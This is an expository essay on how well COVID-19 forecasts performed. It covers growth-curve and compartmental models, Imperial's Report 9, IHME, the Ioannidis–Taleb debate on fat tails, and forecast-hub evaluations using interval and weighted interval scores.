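If the reproduction number during a lockdown is below one, the epidemic shrinks. If it is above one, growth slows for a while, then becomes exponential again at a lower rate until too few people are left to infect. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend alone doesn't show that a lockdown will work.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools closed. The model matched those data well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening epidemic and continued exponential growth. It gave a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak.

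Active cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't refute the 26% figure, which applied to the measures in place before 30 March, when the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. To predict the peak, a forecaster would also have had to predict that closure.

Better data would have helped only partly. Castro and colleagues also generated error-free data from their own model, using values for which the epidemic slows but keeps growing. When they fitted the model to the growth phase alone, it gave a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed. The model correctly showed that growth was likely to continue, so the paper's claim that prediction is impossible is a little too strong. But the projections still diverged widely within weeks, because small differences in the growth rate compound every day.

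The fit also shows that a good match with past data proves little. The typical fitted values imply an R0 of about 20, several times higher than any serious estimate for the original virus. Castro and colleagues warn that such values are only "effective", meaning they compensate for whatever the model leaves out.

Predicting the end was hard even after the peak. With data up to 9 May, three weeks after Spain's peak, the estimated date on which the country would have fewer than 1,000 active cases was uncertain by about three months. The estimate was centred on the end of October, but by then Spain was in a second wave. Logistic and similar curves do worse in such cases because they can't represent an epidemic that slows without stopping, or a plateau that lasts for months.

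### A retest with three American waves

In *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (June 2026), Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues tested ten kinds of model on daily US case counts from three waves in 2020 and 2021. Three were growth curves: a generalised logistic curve, the Richards curve and the Gompertz curve. The last two needn't be symmetrical, so the test shows whether dropping symmetry is enough.

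The researchers fitted each model to between 30 and 80 days of data and forecast the next 30 days. The table gives the share of days on which cases fell inside the 95% range.

| Model | Summer 2020 | Winter 2020–21 | Summer and autumn 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised logistic | 27% | 5% | 14% |
| Richards | 26% | 9% | 12% |
| Gompertz | 63% | 16% | 12% |
| SIR | 75% | 61% | 47% |
| SEIR | 75% | 60% | 65% |

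None of the five came close to 95%, but the compartmental models did much better than the growth curves in every wave. The Gompertz curve performed respectably only in the first wave.

The gap in the third wave is partly due to the SEIR model's ranges being three to four times as wide as those of the growth curves. The central forecasts of the Gompertz curve and the SEIR model were about equally accurate, with a typical error of about 72,000 cases a day, but the Gompertz ranges were far too narrow for errors of that size.

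Karami and colleagues made the ranges by adding random noise of 20% to the past data and refitting each model 300 times. The ranges therefore reflect the effect of small errors in the data, but not the possibility that the epidemic stops following that kind of curve. In the third wave, the growth curves' ranges contained the observed values on only 21% to 22% of the days used for fitting, so the method understated the uncertainty even before the forecast began. A different method could have narrowed the gap. The test also used corrected data that nobody had at the time, which probably made the task easier for every model.

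### IHME's defence and the use of a short horizon

IHME had stated most of these limitations itself. In its April paper, it forecast only the first wave, assumed that distancing would continue until deaths were very low, and said the main limitation was its use of earlier epidemic curves to define the likely path of later ones. It also promised regular updates. A hospital that looked at the whole forecast range would have seen that deaths could be more than twice the central forecast.

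The forecasts also did some good. According to IHME, they made it clear to the University of Washington's hospitals that they had to add capacity quickly, and the hospitals postponed non-urgent operations and reorganised their beds. For planning capacity, overestimating patient numbers in late March was safer than underestimating them, although it still meant that patients waited for treatment and hospitals lost income. The late-April forecasts of empty intensive-care wards made the more dangerous mistake of predicting too few patients.

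The condition about distancing excuses the forecasts' errors less than it seems to. IHME presented its figures as forecasts of what was most likely, not as one scenario among several, and deaths were already falling more slowly than forecast while the restrictions were in force. A Johns Hopkins review, *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, had pointed out that the method could not easily capture slow declines or resurgences. IHME in effect conceded this point when it changed its method in May.

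The change seems to have worked. *International COVID-19 mortality forecast visualization* describes a policymaker who compares models in mid-December 2020 and finds that IHME's is one of the two most accurate for long-range forecasts in rich countries. This is to IHME's credit, but it doesn't support the bell curve, which IHME had given up months before.

Curves are more useful over a week or two, when most of the people who will fall ill or die have already caught the virus. *Effect of mitigation measures on the spreading of COVID-19 in hard-hit states* checked IHME's forecasts of each state's total deaths one week ahead, in late April 2020. The average error was 10.7%, and the paper's own model did slightly better, at 8.9%. These percentages are of the running total, and most of those deaths had already happened when the forecasts were made. Nationally, a week's deaths were then a little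 under a quarter of the total, so an error of 10.7% in the total was almost half of the new deaths that IHME had to predict.

A single growth curve can fail even over five days. When Karami and colleagues tested the three growth curves with only ten days of past data, the curves' 95% ranges contained between 17% and 43% of outcomes five days ahead. Simple exponential smoothing, which averages recent days and predicts that the next days will match that average, had the best weighted interval score at that horizon in all three waves.

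Adding several curves together works much better. *An ensemble n-sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic trajectories* treats an epidemic as a series of smaller, overlapping ones, each with its own growth curve. For American deaths ten days ahead, the method's 95% ranges contained 87% to 89% of outcomes. The method can follow a plateau or a second rise once either appears in the data, but it can't predict when a government will reopen bars. It may still be accurate enough for a hospital planning next week's shifts.

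## Worst-case projections and the response they provoke

IHME distrusted models that projected millions of deaths by ignoring how people would respond. The most famous such projection came from Imperial College London on 16 March 2020, ten days before IHME's own forecast. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) projected that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow it. They considered such complete inaction unlikely.

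### Half a million deaths

The Imperial model simulated individual people, who could catch the virus at home, at school, at work or elsewhere. The main scenario used an R0 of 2.4 and a mean generation time of 6.5 days.

At that R0, growth stops once 58% of people are immune, but many people are infectious at that moment, so the virus goes on spreading for a while. In the simplest model, the final share of people infected, z, satisfies

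z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

which gives 88%. The Imperial simulation gave 81%, probably because people in it keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die. For a population of 65 million, that makes about 475,000 deaths, close to the figure from the full simulation.

The projected death toll depended more on the fatality rate than on R0. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increased the toll from 410,000 to 550,000. Varying only the fatality rate across its 95% interval, 0.4% to 1.4%, implies a range of 230,000 to 790,000 deaths, but the report gave only the single figure of 510,000.

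The model underestimated how fast the virus would spread. Its R0 was based partly on Li and colleagues' low estimate of the growth rate. Infections in the model doubled about every five days, while reported cases outside China were doubling about every four.

Ferguson and colleagues also compared two kinds of response. One was mitigation, in which a government slows the epidemic but lets it run its course. In the best version they modelled, people with symptoms stayed at home, their households quarantined, and people over 70 kept away from others for four months. This halved the projected deaths, but Britain would still have needed eight times as many intensive-care beds as it could provide.

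Under suppression, a government pushes the reproduction number below one and tries to keep it there. The strictest version added distancing for everyone and closed schools and universities. The government would impose these two measures when weekly intensive-care cases passed a threshold and lift them when cases fell to a quarter of that level. At an R0 of 2.4, distancing had to be in force for 71% to 78% of a two-year period. The report warned that measures might have to last until a vaccine was available, "potentially 18 months or more", and that infections would rebound quickly if governments relaxed them.

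### The scenarios and the outcomes

| Scenario | Projected deaths | Nearest real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, no response | 510,000 | None |
| Britain, mitigation | About 250,000 | None |
| Britain, strictest suppression, two years | 8,700 to 39,000 | 75,346 in the UK by the end of 2020 |
| US, no response | 2.2 million | None |
| US, mitigation | 1.1 to 1.2 million | 336,802 by the end of 2020 |

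No country tested the first scenario, because people everywhere changed their behaviour. Britain closed its schools and told people to stay at home within about a week of Report 9. Its policy was closest to the suppression scenario, although it had no automatic trigger for new restrictions. Deaths passed the top of the range projected for that scenario in less than ten months, so the projection was too low, even though some people remember the report only for exaggeration.

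American deaths eventually passed one million, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. That total is close to the mitigation figure, but it doesn't confirm the model, because the deaths came over more than two years, with vaccines and new variants that the model didn't include.

The report was more accurate about duration. England lifted most of its legal limits on social contact in July 2021, 16 months after the report. In one of the report's simulations, relaxing measures in September led to a large epidemic later in the year. Britain relaxed its restrictions in the summer of 2020 and had a second wave that autumn and winter.

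### Forecasts that defeat themselves

People who believe a frightening projection may stay at home and so prevent the projected deaths. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that nobody can judge a forecast by its accuracy once it has changed what people do. Their example is Fauci's warning in June 2020 that the United States could reach 100,000 new cases a day, which they read as describing what would happen if people did nothing. The country passed that number in early November anyway, so a warning doesn't always prevent the outcome it describes.

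To see how a forecast can change its own outcome, suppose people cut their contacts by 1% for every 10,000 deaths that a forecaster announces for Britain. If the forecaster announces 510,000, people cut their contacts by 51%, R falls to about 1.2, and the simplest model gives about 166,000 deaths. If the forecaster announces 166,000 instead, people cut their contacts by only 17%, and about 470,000 die. The forecast matches the outcome only if the forecaster announces about 357,000.

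Forecasters can allow for a forecast's own effect only if they know how people will react to it, and in March 2020 nobody knew. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* makes a similar point in reply to critics who blamed modellers for predicting "mountains of dead bodies". Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* that governments make forecasting harder when they keep changing the rules.

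Early projections for Hubei overshot because of a similar response, although that response began before the projections were published. Eight days after Wuhan's lockdown began, Wu and colleagues projected that the city's epidemic would peak around April if transmission didn't fall. At their estimated growth rate, most of the city's people would have caught the virus by mid-March, but by then new cases had almost stopped.

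This was a projection, and the condition it depended on didn't hold. Others made forecasts by extending the trend. *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* (Petropoulos and Makridakis, 2020) assumed that the disease would keep following its past pattern, but stressed the large uncertainty and the unequal risks of forecasting too high or too low. Extending a trend can't account for a future lockdown, so these forecasts tend to be too high once one starts to work.

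### A successful warning or a wrong model?

Modellers can always answer critics by saying that the warning worked. We can check this claim by examining the projection's inputs separately.

The virus was at least as deadly as Imperial had assumed. Recchia and colleagues used a later estimate for Britain of 11.8 deaths per 1,000 infections, compared with nine in Report 9. That estimate also came from Imperial, so it isn't independent, but a much lower rate is hard to reconcile with the number of deaths. If 81% of the British population had caught the virus by the end of 2020, the 75,346 deaths would imply a fatality rate of only 0.14%. With that many people immune, a large winter wave would also have been very unlikely.

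Deaths stayed far below the projected 510,000 mainly because far fewer people caught the virus, about 6.4 million in Britain by the end of 2020. The lower number of infections doesn't show how much of the difference was due to government orders. *The coronavirus response* criticises the assumptions behind Report 9, which compares each policy with a projection for doing nothing. Subtracting actual deaths from that projection credits the policy with the effect of everything people would have done without it.

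Sweden is a useful case because it never ordered its population to stay at home. Its Public Health Agency could have adapted its flu models, as Imperial had done. According to *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work*, the agency did not, partly because others' projections for Sweden didn't fit the data from Wuhan and Lombardy. At Report 9's death rate for Britain, an unchecked epidemic would have killed about 80,000 Swedes, while roughly 10,000 died of COVID-19 in 2020.

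But Swedes did change their habits. Taleb and colleagues cite a large drop in restaurant visits, which they attribute to voluntary isolation. Americans changed theirs too, before most states ordered them to. One reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog pointed out that by 16 March many companies had switched to remote work and school districts had begun to close, so the scenario behind the 2.2 million projection was already out of date.

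Sweden's death toll suggests that voluntary changes in behavior can prevent a large share of the deaths an unchecked epidemic would cause, but it doesn't show that government orders are useless. In 2020, Sweden had roughly ten times as many deaths per person as Norway or Finland, which imposed stricter rules early, although the countries also differed in how widely the virus had spread before anyone reacted.

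### Georgia reopens

On 24 April 2020, as Georgia prepared to reopen some businesses, researchers in Boston and Atlanta released an online simulator. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *New Online COVID-19 Model Reveals How Lifting or Extending Different Social-Distancing Measures* (2020), more than 23,000 people in Georgia could die even if the state lifted its restrictions gradually over the next month. The simulator projected about 2,000 deaths if the state kept its restrictions until July.

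Ioannidis and colleagues list this as a failed prediction of 23,000 deaths within a month, when 896 occurred. The count of 896 is right. Georgia's death toll rose from 1,036 on 28 April (Rough Draft Atlanta, 2020) to 1,933 on 27 May (Beckett, Dominguez-Mirazo and colleagues, *Spread of COVID-19 through Georgia, USA*, 2020).

But the month in the press release was how long the state would take to lift its restrictions. 11Alive's *COVID-19 simulator sees a second wave of cases in Georgia* reported at the time that the 23,000 deaths were projected for August. One of the simulator's developers expected the spike two to three months after reopening. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described projected deaths rising slowly through July and then sharply.

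The projection was still four to six times too high, though not 26 times. Georgia had recorded 3,825 deaths by 1 August, according to the Georgia Emergency Management Agency's *Situation Report #135* (2020), and 5,632 by 31 August, according to 11Alive's *Coronavirus in Georgia*.

The state had also reopened sooner than the scenario assumed, so the developers can't attribute the error to official restrictions staying in place. They probably erred in assuming that people would return to their old habits when the rules allowed it. IHME assumed that many Georgians would stay at home, and its projection of nearly 5,000 deaths by August was much closer.

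Some national projections failed more clearly. In early May, the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model projected 350,000 American deaths by the end of June if states reopened. Many did, and Ioannidis and colleagues give the actual number as 122,700. An internal government document from the same week projected 3,000 deaths a day by 1 June, but the country recorded 731 that day.

On 27 March the physician Ezekiel Emanuel predicted 100 million American cases within four weeks, with cases doubling every four days. At that rate, cases would grow 128-fold in four weeks, so reaching 100 million required nearly 800,000 existing infections and growth that continued despite the restrictions. By 28 April the country had just passed one million confirmed cases.

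One forecast in the list of failures proved correct. On 10 June, Ashish Jha of Harvard said that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September even if daily deaths didn't rise. Ioannidis and colleagues objected that daily deaths had soon fallen well below the 800 to 1,000 that Jha had cited. Deaths then rose again, and the total passed 200,000 in late September.

### Did the forecasts do harm?

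The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) describes a debate the institute arranged about these failures. Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, and Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, prepared essays for publication at the same time. They then wrote longer papers answering each other.

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) blame failed forecasts on poor data, wrong assumptions, secret methods, coding errors, groupthink and the tendency of extreme forecasts to attract attention. They also criticise models that treat everyone as equally likely to meet everyone else, because this can exaggerate how many people will catch the virus. Small errors in a growth rate also become huge errors in the number of cases, a problem they consider impossible to fix.

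Several of these criticisms fit Report 9 poorly. It used a separate fatality rate for each age group, from 0.002% for young children to 9.3% for people over 80. Secrecy was a fair complaint in March 2020, but the team later released its code. *CovidSim Report 9* (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon) provides independently certified files for reproducing the results. That makes a coding error an unlikely explanation for the large numbers, but doesn't show that the assumptions were right.

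Ioannidis and colleagues also doubted that restrictions could cut deaths 25-fold, from 510,000 to 20,000. They cited American cities in 1918, where restrictions seemed to reduce total deaths by only 10% to 20%. Those cities lifted their measures and had no vaccine to wait for, so they are a poor test of two years of suppression. The doubt was still reasonable, and Britain's death toll supports it.

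The same passage includes an estimate that the 1918 flu killed about 100 times as large a share of infected people as COVID-19 did. This can't be right. Even if the flu had killed one in ten infected people, COVID-19 would have killed one in 1,000. At that rate, the American deaths of 2020 would imply 337 million infections, more than the country's population.

The argument that worst-case projections did harm is stronger. New York's governor said projections had shown the state could need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but its hospitals had 18,569 COVID-19 patients when intensive-care numbers began to fall in April. Hospitals elsewhere were partly empty. They postponed cancer treatment, lost income and laid off staff, and some people with heart attacks stayed away.

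It is unclear how much of this was due to the forecasts. A person with chest pains may have avoided the hospital for fear of catching the virus there, whatever the models showed. Ioannidis and colleagues also warn that long lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025, but that figure is also a projection and needs the same scrutiny as Imperial's.

### Fat tails

Taleb and colleagues think that arguing about whether the numbers were too high misses the point. A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. For very large x, the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people then falls roughly as

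P(deaths > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The smaller α is, the fatter the tail. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and no amount of data gives a stable estimate of it. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 2,500 years of epidemics, estimated α to be below 1, and concluded that the death tolls are extremely fat-tailed.

Exponential growth can produce such a tail. Suppose an outbreak multiplies by e^(rt) in t days, and the unknown growth rate r follows an exponential distribution with mean m. Then

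P(growth > x) = P(r > ln(x)/t) = x^(−1/(mt))

so α is 1/(mt) and shrinks as the horizon gets longer. With a mean growth rate of 0.1 a day, α reaches 1 after ten days, and from then on the expected size is infinite.

The infinite average is an artefact, because a real epidemic can't kill more people than exist and no virus grows at the extreme rates this distribution allows. But uncertainty about growth does raise the expected toll, as the estimates from Wuhan also showed, and a single central figure doesn't reflect this.

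Taleb and colleagues conclude that governments should act early without waiting for a forecast, just as passengers who doubt their pilot should get off before take-off. They recommend quarantine for travellers, limits on superspreading events, and masks, and they see lockdowns as a consequence of failing to take these steps in time. They also dismiss forecasts of yes-or-no questions as useless for managing risk. The 200,000-case question illustrates their complaint, since a forecaster would have received the same score if the total had been 20 million.

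Ioannidis and colleagues reply that Cirillo and Taleb used only the 72 most noticed epidemics and ignored countless smaller ones. Taleb and colleagues answer that they were studying epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random samples of 30 from the 72 also give an α below 1. Resampling can't reveal epidemics that nobody recorded, but leaving out small outbreaks has little effect on the shape of the tail.

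They matter more for someone judging a new outbreak, because most outbreaks may never reach 1,000 deaths. Even among those that do, the risk depends heavily on α. If the formula holds from 1,000 deaths upwards, one in 1,000 such epidemics kills more than a million people when α is 1, compared with one in 32 when α is 0.5.

The cost of precaution is a bigger problem for Taleb's argument. Ioannidis and colleagues compare a long lockdown to fire insurance that costs more than the house. They also ask whether a government should prepare for a worst case with a 0.1% chance or one far less likely, since a fat tail has no natural end. Taleb and colleagues reply that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when a risk threatens survival, and that people would have avoided restaurants and hotels even without a lockdown.

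The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Ioannidis supported short lockdowns in March 2020 and favours masks and avoiding mass gatherings. They disagree mainly about how to respond to new evidence. Taleb and colleagues say that learning about a disease doesn't make its tail any thinner. This seems wrong for COVID-19, because by June researchers knew enough about its fatality rate to rule out the worst possibilities. Taleb's argument was much stronger in January, when they knew far less and checking travellers was cheap.

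### "Some" forecasting

Andrew Gelman of Columbia University signals his disagreement in the title of *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). He agrees with Taleb that single-number forecasts are close to useless but adds that forecasting a whole distribution is "really hard". He accepts the criticism of IHME but doesn't think its model represents the more serious ones. He also defends Ferguson's earlier forecasts against a critic who had judged them by their upper limits alone. Gelman discloses that he had helped with some of Imperial's modelling, so he wasn't a neutral judge of it.

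He also complained that Ioannidis had listed other people's errors but left out his own. On 17 March 2020, the day after Report 9, Ioannidis published an essay on the lack of reliable data. Science-Based Medicine's *This would translate to about 10,000 deaths* quotes its best-known passage, in which Ioannidis calculated that about 10,000 Americans would die if the virus infected 1% of the population and killed 0.3% of those infected.

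Ioannidis says the figure of 10,000 deaths was one of two extreme scenarios, the other being 40 million, and that the essay's message was that nobody knew. Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair*, which the magazine later had to correct, defended him on similar grounds. It is fair to call the 10,000 a scenario, but he described the 0.3% fatality rate as a "mid-range guess", and the essay gave little reason to expect a new virus to stop after infecting one person in a hundred.

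On 9 April, CNN and the Washington Post quoted his forecast, an "informed estimate" that COVID-19 would cause fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season. About a week later the country had recorded 31,647 deaths, according to CIDRAP's *States grapple with timing of reopening as COVID-19 deaths spike*, and by 28 April it had recorded 58,947. By the end of June, the total was three times his upper limit.

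Eight days after Gelman's post, a new version of the paper included what Ioannidis called "a fool's confession". He blamed himself for behaving like an expert and giving journalists the certainty they wanted. He also wrote that he had overlooked reporting delays and a broader definition of COVID-19 deaths, and hadn't imagined that nursing homes would remain so poorly protected.

Nursing home deaths explain only part of the error. They made up 42% to 52% of American deaths, so without them the total at the end of June would still have been about 59,000 to 71,000.

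## How often reality fell inside the stated ranges

Most of the famous forecasts of spring 2020 became famous by failing or by frightening people, so they can't show how reliable epidemic forecasting is in general. A fair test, which has existed since April 2020, needs a large number of ordinary forecasts, stored with their dates and scored by the same rule however they turned out.

### Forecast hubs

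A forecast hub is a public archive to which many teams submit predictions of the same quantities in the same format. The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in early April 2020. By May 2022 it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The contributors included university epidemiologists, Google, Microsoft, US Army engineers, people with no affiliation and two people at secondary schools.

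Most teams forecast each of the next four weeks, for as many places as they liked. They gave quantiles instead of a single number. The 97.5% quantile, for example, is the number the team thinks the outcome has a 97.5% chance of not exceeding. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of the 95% interval. The hub asked for 23 quantiles for deaths and seven for cases, and later compared them with the counts Johns Hopkins University collected.

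The archive records the date of each forecast, so a team can't improve its forecast afterwards. The team also can't easily excuse a failure by calling the forecast a scenario, because the hub asked for predictions that allowed for every possible change in policy, behaviour and the virus. In practice, most models still made some assumption about these. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) covers 28 models, and only seven of them explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

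The hub also ran a baseline model, which predicts that each of the next four weeks will be like the most recent one. It bases the width of its intervals on how much the counts have changed in the past. The baseline contains no epidemiology, so there is little reason to prefer a model that can't beat it.

### Scoring an interval

Besides coverage, the hubs use a score that charges for width. For an interval from l to u, the interval score is

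IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

Here α is the probability that the forecast gives to outcomes outside the interval. For a 95% interval it is 0.05, so the score rises by 40 points for each case between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. Lower scores are better. If 20,000 cases occur, a 95% interval of 8,000 to 12,000 is 4,000 wide and misses by 8,000, so it scores 4,000 + 40 × 8,000 = 324,000. An interval of 5,000 to 25,000 contains the outcome, so it scores only its width, 20,000.

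The narrow interval is sometimes the better choice. If 10,000 cases occur, it scores 4,000 and the wide one still scores 20,000. If the only possible outcomes are 10,000 cases and the larger outbreak, the narrow interval has the better average score when the larger outbreak has less than a 5% chance of happening.

The multiplier of 2/α gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Raising the top of a 95% interval by one case always adds one point to the penalty, but it removes 40 points if the outcome is higher still. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty until the chance of a higher outcome falls to one in 40, or 2.5%, which is the chance that a 95% interval should leave above its top.

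The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median forecast, m. Bracher and colleagues give it as

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

where y is the outcome and K is the number of intervals. The table shows the score for two forecasters who have the same median but different confidence.

| | Confident forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10,000 | 10,000 |
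| 50% interval | 9,300 to 10,700 | 8,000 to 14,000 |
| 95% interval | 8,000 to 12,000 | 5,000 to 25,000 |
| WIS if 20,000 cases occur | 9,100 | 5,200 |
| WIS if 10,000 cases occur | 180 | 800 |

A forecaster who gave only the number 10,000 would score 10,000 in the first case and zero in the second, because the WIS of a single-number forecast is the size of its error.

The WIS penalises bad misses much less than the interval score for a 95% interval does. It multiplies each interval's score by α/2, which cancels the factor of 2/α in the penalty, so each case by which the outcome falls outside an interval adds one point for that interval. Bracher and colleagues accept that this may be too lenient where a single misguided forecast could have severe consequences. They suggest that the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, may suit such situations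 better. The two scores can rank forecasters differently. In one of their examples, a hospital needs 190 beds. One forecaster had given a 5% chance that it would need more than 118, and another had given a 5% chance that it would need more than 128. The first forecaster, whose distribution is more spread out, does better on the logarithmic score. The second does better on the WIS, with numbers that are closer to 190 and would have led the hospital to prepare a few more beds.

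Evaluators usually report a relative WIS, which is a model's score divided by the baseline's, adjusted for forecasts that some teams didn't submit. A value of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline, and a value above 1 means the model did worse.

### American deaths

Cramer and colleagues scored 79 weeks of forecasts of weekly deaths, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, performed best overall. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes in the 50 states, and its 50% intervals contained 53%. The typical model was far more overconfident, with median coverage of 79% for the 28 models' 95% intervals, so about one outcome in five fell outside instead of the expected one in 20.

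Some models with poor coverage still had good scores, and the reverse.

| Model | 95% interval coverage | 50% interval coverage | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 52% | 22% | 0.75 |
| IHME-SEIR | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 3.17 |

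Only three of the 28 models had better 95% coverage than the baseline. A rule that uses no information about how epidemics spread can be well calibrated if its intervals reflect the size of its past errors. Two in five of the 95% intervals from IHME's later, compartmental model missed the actual number of deaths, but the model still had a lower overall error than the baseline because its central forecasts were closer. It was a reasonable choice for a single estimate of next week's deaths, but the baseline's range was a better guide to how bad things might get.

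The epiforecasts model, by contrast, had respectable coverage, but its average error was nearly three times the baseline's, probably because a few of its forecasts were wildly wrong.

Among the teams that forecast all 50 states, the error was about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Most models' coverage hardly changed over those four weeks, because their intervals widened roughly as much as they needed to. The baseline's error grew faster, almost doubling, so 19 models beat it at four weeks but only 11 at one week. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead, with errors 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. The largest part of that increase came from outcomes above their intervals, because the teams hadn't allowed enough for another wave.

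### American cases

Forecasts of reported cases did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between late July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for the states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. These detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline.

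Coverage was poor even on average. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at the national, state or county level. One model's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at all three levels, while the lowest coverage for these intervals was 23%. That model, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models using weights its team chose by hand every week. But it stopped forecasting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves that other teams found hardest to predict. Coverage, unlike the relative weighted interval score, isn't adjusted for the weeks a model missed.

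The average also hides how coverage changed over time. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% while cases were growing in the winter of 2020, in the Delta wave and in the Omicron wave. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts had coverage below 50%. The last case forecasts that CDC published, in December 2021, were the worst. In most places, the number of cases was outside the ensemble's 95% interval at every horizon from one to four weeks.

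Lopez and colleagues checked whether faulty data explained the misses. They left out weeks for which a state later revised its count, and separately weeks with implausible jumps, but the results barely changed.

The 9.7 million forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because about 97% of them are for counties, and neighbouring counties tend to have their waves together. The forecasts span only a handful of national waves. Coverage collapsed in three of them, which is strong evidence of a problem, but the exact averages would have been different with one wave more or less.

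### Why deaths were easier

People who die of COVID-19 have usually tested positive some time before, so a forecaster who sees cases rise knows that deaths will follow. All but four of the models in the evaluation of death forecasts used case counts. The French forecasts of hospital admissions cited by Lopez and colleagues had the same advantage and also did well. Case forecasters had no equally reliable early signal. Internet searches, medical claims and surveys improved their forecasts a little, and measurements of the virus in sewage gave mixed results.

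Deaths also change more smoothly than reported cases. Suppose weekly infections jump from 10,000 to 20,000 and stay there. If tests find a constant share of infections one week later, reported cases double in a single week. If one infected person in 100 dies, and the deaths are spread evenly over the third to sixth weeks after infection, weekly deaths rise from 100 to 125, 150, 175 and 200, never increasing by more than 25% in a week.

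Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) give this explanation in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* and add that countries made fewer errors and corrections in counting deaths. They also note that the serial interval of COVID-19 is usually less than a week. A forecast of cases four weeks ahead therefore depends on several generations of infections that haven't happened yet.

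Deaths come too late to guide many decisions, because by the time they occur a government can only prepare for the consequences of earlier infections.

### Europe

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub copied the American format for 32 countries. Sherratt and colleagues evaluated its first year, from March 2021 to March 2022. The individual models had a median relative weighted interval score of 1.04, so more than half of their scores were worse than the baseline's. The ensemble's median was 0.71.

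| Relative WIS of the ensemble | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 |

At four weeks, the ensemble was barely better than the baseline at forecasting cases, but it kept its advantage for deaths. Its 95% intervals for deaths contained the actual number about 95% of the time at every horizon. Its 95% intervals for cases did so only at one week, and contained the actual number less and less often at longer horizons. Sherratt and colleagues advise relying more on forecasts of deaths than of cases beyond two weeks.

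These results may make the forecasts look slightly better than they were, because the evaluation left out forecasts made around any figure that a country later revised by more than 5%. Officials who used the forecasts at the time couldn't have known which figures those would be.

An earlier paper, *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, fixed its method on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts it covered, to guard against evaluators choosing whichever measure made the forecasts look good. Thirteen teams took part as the second wave began. Their intervals were generally too narrow. Several models beat the baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases only at shorter horizons.

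In forecasts of American cases, a rule that predicts no change did better than most teams, even when cases were rising or falling and the rule was bound to miss the direction. Lopez and colleagues found that it did better only because its intervals were wider. The teams often expected a change but were too sure of its size.

### Flu before and after the pandemic

CDC has run a flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21. Flu should be easier to forecast than a new disease because it returns every winter and forecasters have years of data. But the first seasons after the pandemic used a new target, hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu, which had little historical data.

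*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) found that the ensemble's intervals were somewhat too narrow in those seasons, especially at longer horizons.

| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 90% | 84% |
| 2022–23 | 86% | 78% |

In the second season, outcomes fell outside the interval for four-week-ahead forecasts more than four times as often as they should have. Almost every individual model was overconfident too. From October 2022 to January 2023, while admissions were rising fast and then peaking, only one model's 95% intervals contained more than 80% of the outcomes. That model, which relied on human judgement, had too few forecasts to qualify for the whole-season evaluation, so it is unknown whether its coverage would have stayed that high.

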